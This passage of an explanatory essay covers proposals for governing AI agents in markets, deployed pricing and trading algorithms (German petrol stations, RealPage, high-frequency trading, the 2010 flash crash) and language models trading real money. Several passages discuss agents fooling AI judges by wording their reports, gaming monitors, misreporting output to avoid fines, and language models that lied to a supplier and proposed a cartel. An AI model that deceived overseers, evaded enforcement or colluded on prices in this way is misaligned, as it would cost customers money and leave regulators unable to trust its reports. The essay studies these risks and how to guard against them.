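Tomašev and colleagues propose auctions in which every user's agent has the same amount of currency to bid for shared resources, such as computing time. The aim is for no user to prefer another user's purchases and leftover money to their own. But equal budgets don't make the agents equally skilled. In Anthropic's Project Deal, people with the stronger model got better prices although everyone started with $100. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more skilled agents could get better deals and that people without agents would be left out.

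They also want payment to flow back to every agent that contributed to a result. Chang and colleagues' auctions do this on a small scale, with each agent paid for its work by the agent that acts next.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) is more concerned with catastrophe. It argues that many limited agents working together could reach human-level general ability before any single system does, perhaps without anyone noticing. It proposes four layers of protection: market design, safety standards for each agent, monitoring and outside regulation.

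Some of the market rules are familiar economic remedies. An agent that fills a shared database with repetitive text would pay a fee for making the database harder for others to search. Small charges on each interaction would discourage spam. At a tenth of a cent per request, the agents in Anthropic's job-queue experiment would have owed $2,400 for their 2.4 million requests. The charge would deter them only if they, or the owners who instruct them, were trying to keep costs down.

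Other rules require institutions that don't exist yet. Each agent would have an unforgeable identity linked to a legal owner. It would deposit a bond before taking on risky work and lose the bond if an AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. The table compares the main parts of both proposals with the experiments above.

| Part of the proposals | Closest test | What it still assumes |
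|---|---|---|
| Fines for harmful coordination | Worked in *Institutional AI* and, less certainly, in Garra's study | The enforcer sees true sales and knows what fair competition looks like |
| Payment passed back along a chain of agents | Worked for Chang and colleagues | Agents can only bid and don't collude |
| Reputation | Gave a clear signal in Karten and colleagues' car market, but buyers used it poorly | Agents can't cheaply replace a bad name |
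| Identity linked to a legal owner | None of these experiments | Nobody can forge or rent an identity |
| Bonds and AI judges | None of these experiments | Agents can't fool or take over the judge |
| Human approval of important actions | None of these experiments | People can keep up with the agents |

In the second proposal, Tomašev and colleagues would keep the details of monitoring from agents so that they can't game it. The Cournot firms, however, knew which behaviour the program monitored and received a notice of their standing each round. Garra's hidden penalty shows that a fine can work despite secrecy. But a firm that doesn't know what it did wrong may also stop doing something harmless, and its owner would find it harder to challenge a mistaken fine.

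The successful enforcers in these experiments were all fixed programs that read the exact figures and applied the rules automatically. Agents had no way to bribe, persuade or hack them, an advantage that a real enforcer would lack. An AI judge that reads an agent's work is much more exposed to manipulation, because the agent writes the judge's input.

Suppose an agent can gain $5,000 by cheating and the judge catches 90% of cheats. A bond of about $5,600 is enough to deter the agent. If the agent learns to word its reports so that the judge catches only 9%, the bond has to be about $56,000, which many honest agents couldn't afford.

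Tomašev and colleagues recognize that agents could manipulate AI judges, and that a highly capable system might overwhelm the people who check its actions. They rely on several layers of defense, which works well if the layers fail for different reasons. Four layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss one in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but one in ten if the same attacks got past all four. Shared failures could easily occur if the judges, monitors and traders are all copies of one model.

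Researchers could test this weakness by giving agents some influence over the enforcer. In the Cournot market, the simplest way would be to let each firm report its own output. A firm that made 60 units of one product and none of the other could then avoid a fine by reporting 47 and 27.

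## What deployed pricing and trading algorithms have done

Companies have let software set prices and trade shares for many years. Outsiders rarely see the programs, so researchers usually have to infer from prices what they did.

### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) was the first empirical study of how widespread pricing software affects competition. It covers German petrol stations because a rule introduced in 2013, partly out of concern about tacit collusion, requires every station to report each price change to a government unit in real time. Apps use these reports to show drivers where fuel is cheap, but the same data let a station's pricing program detect immediately when a rival undercuts its price.

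Pricing software that learns from past prices and sales became widely available in Germany in 2017, but nobody publishes a list of the petrol stations that bought it. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) describes how researchers inferred adoption from the stations' behaviour. They tracked how often each station changed its price in a day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices and local weather. For each of the four measures, they found the week when the station's behaviour changed most sharply. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changes came within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

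The stations that bought the software may already have been better managed, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. Head offices often help their stations pay for new technology, and their decisions shouldn't depend on how good one local manager is. By this method, adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price, by about 15%.

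Higher margins could come from software that predicts demand better, rather than from weaker competition. Stations with no competitor in their postcode provide a check, because they would also benefit from better predictions but have no rival to collude with.

| Stations in the market | Stations using the software | Effect on margins |
|---|---|---|
| One | The only station | No significant change |
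| Two or three | Some | No significant change |
| Two or three | All | Up 30–40% |

Clark and Ershov put the last figure at almost 40%. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), the notice for a webinar Ershov gave after the study came out, puts it at 30%. In a working version of the paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) equated a 38% rise with 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank.

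The working version also found that margins didn't start to rise until about a year after every station in a market had adopted. Better predictions should have raised margins sooner, so the delay suggests that the programs were learning something about each other. After adoption, stations became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. In the vending-machine simulation, undercutting by a cent was profitable because rivals took a day to respond, whereas a rival that responds within minutes leaves almost no time to profit.

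Hammond and colleagues cite a 2020 version of the study, which found a 28% rise in two-station markets, as strong evidence that the algorithms adapted to collude. The direction of the result has held up better than its size, which has changed as the researchers revised their methods. The 2021 version, for example, used three habits to classify about 30% of stations as adopters. Because fast reactions are one of the habits used to identify adopters, adopters would be expected to react fast, but this doesn't explain why they matched only price cuts or why their margins rose. A more serious problem is that some head offices may have changed their pricing strategy when they bought the software, in which case the method would attribute the effects of both changes to the software.

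The study also doesn't show whether the programs learned separately. Harrington (2024) reports that German stations widely adopted the software of one vendor, a2i Systems. If neighbouring stations had the same supplier, its program might have coordinated their prices without any of them learning to collude. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to find out which stations use which software, and say they know of no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any petrol brand or software firm.

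*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) uses Swedish records of which algorithm each station used and when, information that was missing in Germany. Between 2021 and 2023, only a handful of stations used AI. Their prices changed far more often than before, and their margins were somewhat lower on average, though they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. This is consistent with the German result, in which margins rose only where every rival had also adopted AI. With so few AI stations in Sweden, most of their competitors were probably using something else.

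### High prices without collusion

Prices can also be high because one seller changes its prices faster than the others. Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023) shows that if one firm adopts better pricing technology, all firms can charge more, even though none of them punishes or rewards another.

Suppose two shops sell similar products that cost nothing to make. Each sells 12 units, minus 2 for every dollar of its own price, plus 1 for every dollar of its rival's. If they set prices at the same time, each charges $4 and earns $32. Now suppose the second shop can change its price every hour and the first only once a week. The first shop knows that if it charges more, the second will too.

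| | First shop's price | Second shop's price | First shop's profit | Second shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal speed | $4.00 | $4.00 | $32.00 | $32.00 |
| Second shop is faster | $4.29 | $4.07 | $32.14 | $33.15 |

Both shops gain and customers pay more. The faster shop gains more than its rival because it can charge slightly less. A regulator looking for punishments would find none.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* cites a 2022 study by Leon Musolff of Amazon, where many sellers use repricing software. The study found patterns consistent with tacit collusion. Some programs regularly raised their prices after a period of undercutting, which encouraged competitors to raise theirs. A seller can write such a rule in a line of code, without a learning algorithm.

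### RealPage and rents

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Critics say the software helped landlords charge as much as possible by drawing on confidential data (Rico, 2025). Landlords supplied figures that rivals couldn't find on listings websites, such as the rents tenants had actually agreed to and how many flats were empty. The software pooled these figures across landlords and recommended a rent for each flat. Landlords could reject a recommendation, and RealPage has long argued that its advice was lawful and sometimes led to lower rents.

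An adviser shared by several landlords can recommend rent increases that separate advisers would not. Suppose a landlord has 100 flats at $1,500 a month and considers raising the rent by $50. Four tenants would leave, so the landlord's monthly income would fall from $150,000 to $148,800, and an adviser working only for this landlord would recommend against the increase. But suppose the adviser also works for other landlords, and three of the four tenants would move into those landlords' empty flats. The other landlords would gain $4,500 a month, more than the $1,200 the first would lose, so an adviser that maximized its clients' total income would recommend the increase. It would have all its clients' data from the start, so it wouldn't need the million rounds of trial and error that the Q-learning sellers needed.

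The US government and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords as defendants in January 2025. They alleged a violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing (Department of Justice, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al*, 2025). RealPage settled in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing. ProPublica reports that the company agreed to stop offering software that uses landlords' confidential data to recommend rents, and to stop running surveys to collect such data. It also accepted a court-appointed monitor.

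MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the court's approval of the settlement in May, but its summary called the approval preliminary. A judge had issued a final judgment against one landlord, LivCor, by early July, and the government filed a proposed settlement with another, Willow Bridge, in July. CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent Software* notes that the federal settlement did not end separate lawsuits by state attorneys general or a class action by tenants in Tennessee. Greystar, the largest US landlord, had already agreed to pay $50 million to settle the tenants' claims.

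The settlement still allows RealPage to train its models on confidential data that is at least a year old. Data that old can't show which nearby buildings are full today, but a model could still learn from it that landlords lose few tenants when they raise rents in areas where most large landlords follow the same advice. Whether the settlement lowers rents will depend partly on how much of the software's effect on rents came from current information.

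Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim compared US apartment buildings that used this kind of software with others in the same market. Landlords using it raised rents more in good times and cut them more in downturns, which suggests that the software helped them respond to demand. In a recession, they filled apartments that would otherwise have stood empty. But the pattern of rents also fitted coordination better than independent pricing, and the researchers estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the average rent of the apartments affected. In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers put the cost at about $70 a month, or $3.8 billion for 2023. Both figures are uncertain, as the gap between them shows, because they depend on a model of what landlords would have charged if each had set rents alone, which nobody can observe.

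### Why competition law depends on agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Two petrol stations that watch each other's signs and separately decide to keep prices high don't violate Section 1, because they haven't agreed to anything. European law also requires an agreement or some form of concerted conduct.

Courts have good reasons to look for communication, though this seems to leave a gap in the law, since drivers pay the same whether or not sellers communicate. Sellers can charge the same high price because their costs rose, and courts can't directly observe managers' reasons for not undercutting. A ban on high prices alone would also be hard to obey. A station can't ignore a price displayed across the road, and a judge who ordered it to compete harder would have to specify what price was low enough.

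Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, show that sellers can reach the monopoly price without sending each other messages, and so can fall outside such a law. In their model, each of two sellers chooses a rule that sets its price according to its rival's, and can revise the rule only occasionally. If there are just two possible prices, the monopoly price is the only equilibrium outcome for standard forms of demand. When a seller's program instantly matches its rival's price, the rival has no reason to undercut it, and knows that the program will follow if it raises its price.

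Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could examine the pricing rules themselves, because a program's rules, unlike a person's, are written in code. They could feed the program simulated price cuts by a rival and flag it if it retaliated. But a firm that isn't colluding also lowers its price when a rival does, so a useful test would have to check what happens next, for instance whether the program cuts its price further than it would if it were only trying to win back customers and then leads prices back up. Language models would be even harder to certify, since small changes in Fish and colleagues' instructions changed the prices their agents charged.

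Cases involving a shared adviser are easier to fit into existing law. Lawyers call it a hub-and-spoke conspiracy when competitors coordinate through a common supplier instead of talking to one another. Using the same supplier isn't enough by itself, though. In August 2025, a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The plaintiffs no longer claimed that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data, whereas the complaint against RealPage centered on such pooling.

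Two states have since made such lawsuits easier. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, bans using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy and bans coercing anyone to adopt its recommendations. The term covers any algorithm that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. The law also lets plaintiffs start a case with less detail. New York's law, signed in October 2025, applies only to housing but is stricter. It treats landlords as having agreed not to compete if they knowingly or recklessly set rents with software that combines data from several landlords. RealPage challenged the New York law in court in November 2025, arguing that it violates free speech.

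Both laws target shared software. Two sellers would probably break neither law if their separate programs each learned to keep prices high, as the programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment did.

### How trading programs made shares cheaper to trade

Pricing programs mostly affect one side of a market, while trading programs both buy and sell. The cost of trading a share depends heavily on the spread, the gap between the highest price any buyer offers and the lowest price any seller asks. If those prices are $10.00 and $10.02, someone who buys a share and immediately sells it loses two cents. Market makers earn the spread by constantly offering to buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one.

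Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld tested whether trading programs narrow the spread in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011). Staff at the New York Stock Exchange used to update its published quotes by hand, which was too slow for programs to use well. In 2003 the exchange began automating the updates, starting with some stocks and adding the rest over several months. The researchers could therefore compare stocks that already had automatic quotes with similar ones that didn't yet. The schedule didn't depend on how each stock's spread was about to change, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than comparing firms that chose to buy software with firms that didn't.

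Automatic quotes led to more algorithmic trading and narrower spreads, particularly for large companies' shares. Market makers also lost less to better-informed traders, because their programs could adjust a quote before those traders exploited it. For a while, the programs' owners kept part of this saving as extra profit, probably because few firms had such programs yet. Most of the benefit came from competition among firms that cared only about their own profits. But the study covers 2001 to 2005, before the fastest trading firms began competing over millionths of a second.

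### The race to be fastest

Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) that the design of stock exchanges makes firms spend too much on speed. Exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. When public news changes what a share is worth, market makers' quotes are briefly out of date, and the first firm to trade against them makes a profit, which traders call sniping.

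Suppose a share is worth $100.00 and ten equally fast firms trade it. One of them offers to sell at $100.01 and to buy at $99.99. News then makes the share worth $100.05. That firm rushes to cancel its offer to sell, while the other nine rush to accept it. The firm cancels in time only one time in ten, and otherwise sells at a four-cent loss.

The firm has to recover those losses from ordinary investors. Suppose there are four ordinary trades for each piece of news. The firm earns one cent on each trade, loses an average of 3.6 cents to snipers and keeps 0.4 cents. Each of the other nine firms has a one-in-ten chance of gaining four cents, so each also makes 0.4 cents on average. Investors therefore pay the ten firms four cents in total, and none of that money pays for better information about the share.

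Suppose one firm buys a faster connection. It wins every race until the others buy one too, and then each again wins one time in ten. They have all paid for equipment that gives none of them an advantage, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. One company spent about $300 million on a cable between Chicago and New York that cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Budish and colleagues studied price gaps between two nearly identical investments, one traded in each city. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the typical profit from catching one hardly changed, so competition on speed affected who got the money without reducing how much there was.

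*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), by Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill, measures these races using 43 days of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015. The messages include the orders that arrived too late, which are needed to identify races but are missing from ordinary trading records. Each large company's shares had about one race a minute. Races typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and were worth only a few pounds each, but together they made up over a fifth of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

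Together, the races cost investors about 0.42 pence for every £100 traded. The researchers estimated that ending them would cut the cost of trading by 17%, and that similar races cost about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. The global figure is less certain than the London one because it depends on other exchanges working in much the same way. Neither figure includes the harm or benefit from trading programs outside these races, so both are consistent with the earlier finding that such programs made trading cheaper.

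### Trading in batches

Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect all the orders that arrive in, say, a tenth of a second and carry them out together at a single price where supply meets demand. Firms would then have less to gain from speed.

First, a small speed advantage would rarely matter. A firm that is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than a market maker can exploit an old quote only when news arrives in the last ten-thousandth of a second of the batch. With batches of a tenth of a second, that happens with one piece of news in a thousand. The rest of the time, the market maker can cancel the quote before the auction.

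Second, when several firms do spot an old quote, they have to compete on price. In the earlier example, if two firms notice that the share is worth $100.05, a bid of $100.02 will lose to one of $100.03, and competition pushes the price towards $100.05. The market maker then sells at close to the new value and loses little, even if it failed to cancel the old quote, so it can offer ordinary investors a narrower spread.

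Like the second-price auction, the rule leaves traders as selfish as before but makes the profitable action one that also benefits others. Investors would wait a fraction of a second longer for each trade, which hardly matters to somebody saving for retirement. The larger obstacle is that one exchange can't easily switch alone, because traders could react to news on a competing exchange while a batch was still open. Budish, Robin Lee and Shim have also argued that exchanges profit from selling fast connections and data, so they have little reason to adopt a design that makes them less valuable. Taiwan's stock exchange ran auctions every few seconds for years and moved to continuous trading in 2020.

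### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. In September 2010, the two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published an account of the crash. It centres on the E-mini, a contract traded in Chicago whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

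1. Prices had been falling all day because of worries about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m., offers to buy the E-mini had fallen by more than half since the morning.
2. At 2:32, a large fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
3. High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts. These firms rarely hold much for long, so at about 2:41 they began to sell too.
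4. With few other buyers, the firms traded the same contracts rapidly among themselves. In 14 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The higher volume made the selling program sell faster.
5. By 2:45, offers to buy the E-mini had fallen to less than 1% of the morning's level, and its price had dropped by about 5% in less than five minutes.
6. At 2:45:28, the Chicago exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.
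7. Many automated firms had meanwhile stopped trading individual shares because prices looked wrong. The only offers left for some shares were placeholders that nobody had expected to use. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

In step 4, the selling program sold more as trading volume rose, as if higher volume meant more willing buyers. Suppose that traders normally exchange 10,000 contracts a minute, and the program sells 900 of them. If high-frequency firms then pass the same contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 50,000, the program sells 4,500, though no more people want to own them. The program did exactly what its user had specified, and each firm that stopped trading was sensible to avoid losses it didn't understand. The harm came from how these programs interacted, and a safety test of any single one might have missed it.

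Researchers still disagree about how much each factor contributed to the crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko et al., 2017) found that high-frequency traders didn't start the crash and traded that day much as they usually did, but that this ordinary behaviour made the fall worse. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao with misleading other traders by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year. His orders added to the pressure on prices, but he had used the same tactic on many days without a crash.

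### Circuit breakers

Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades that evening, and US regulators soon introduced automatic limits. From June 2010, trading in a large company's shares paused for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. In 2013, regulators replaced this with a rule that keeps trades within a band around the average price of the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies, and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds. Regulators also banned the placeholder quotes. Separate rules now halt the whole market if the S&P 500 falls by 7% or 13%, except near the end of the trading day, and close it for the day after a fall of 20%.

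Like the fines in the Cournot experiment, these pauses are automatic, but they work for a different reason. Most firms in the crash would have been happy to buy once they could tell that prices were sensible, so nobody needed a penalty for bad conduct. Even five seconds was long enough for some of them to return to the market.

A trading halt that protects one security can also make another harder to price. On 24 August 2015, the new system halted trading almost 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its shares by buying one and selling the other. They couldn't do that safely while either was halted, so some funds fell much further than the shares they owned.

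### Language models with real money

Language models have a much shorter record in real markets. In October 2025, the company Nof1 gave six of them $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for about two weeks. Two made money, led by Alibaba's Qwen3 Max with a gain of about 22%, and four lost money, including GPT-5, which lost more than 60%. One short run is not enough to separate skill from luck. The $10,000 accounts were also far too small to move prices, so the contest is little guide to what would happen if thousands of such agents traded together. Anthropic's Project Deal produced clearer gains for buyers and sellers, but only among Anthropic employees spending the company's money.

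Predicting the effects of these agents from those of older software would be risky. A petrol station's program can only change prices, whereas language models running vending machines lied to a supplier, sold to a competitor and proposed a cartel by email. The firms that bought older programs also expected to profit from them. If stations facing weak competition were keener to automate, the next group of adopters may see smaller gains.

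Authorities could also trace each of the older systems' orders or recommendations to a person or company. This let exchanges cancel trades after the flash crash, prosecutors charge Sarao, and the government sue RealPage. Charging Sarao still took almost five years. In that time, an agent that opens accounts under new names, like the dishonest car seller in *Agent Bazaar*, could have moved its money many times.
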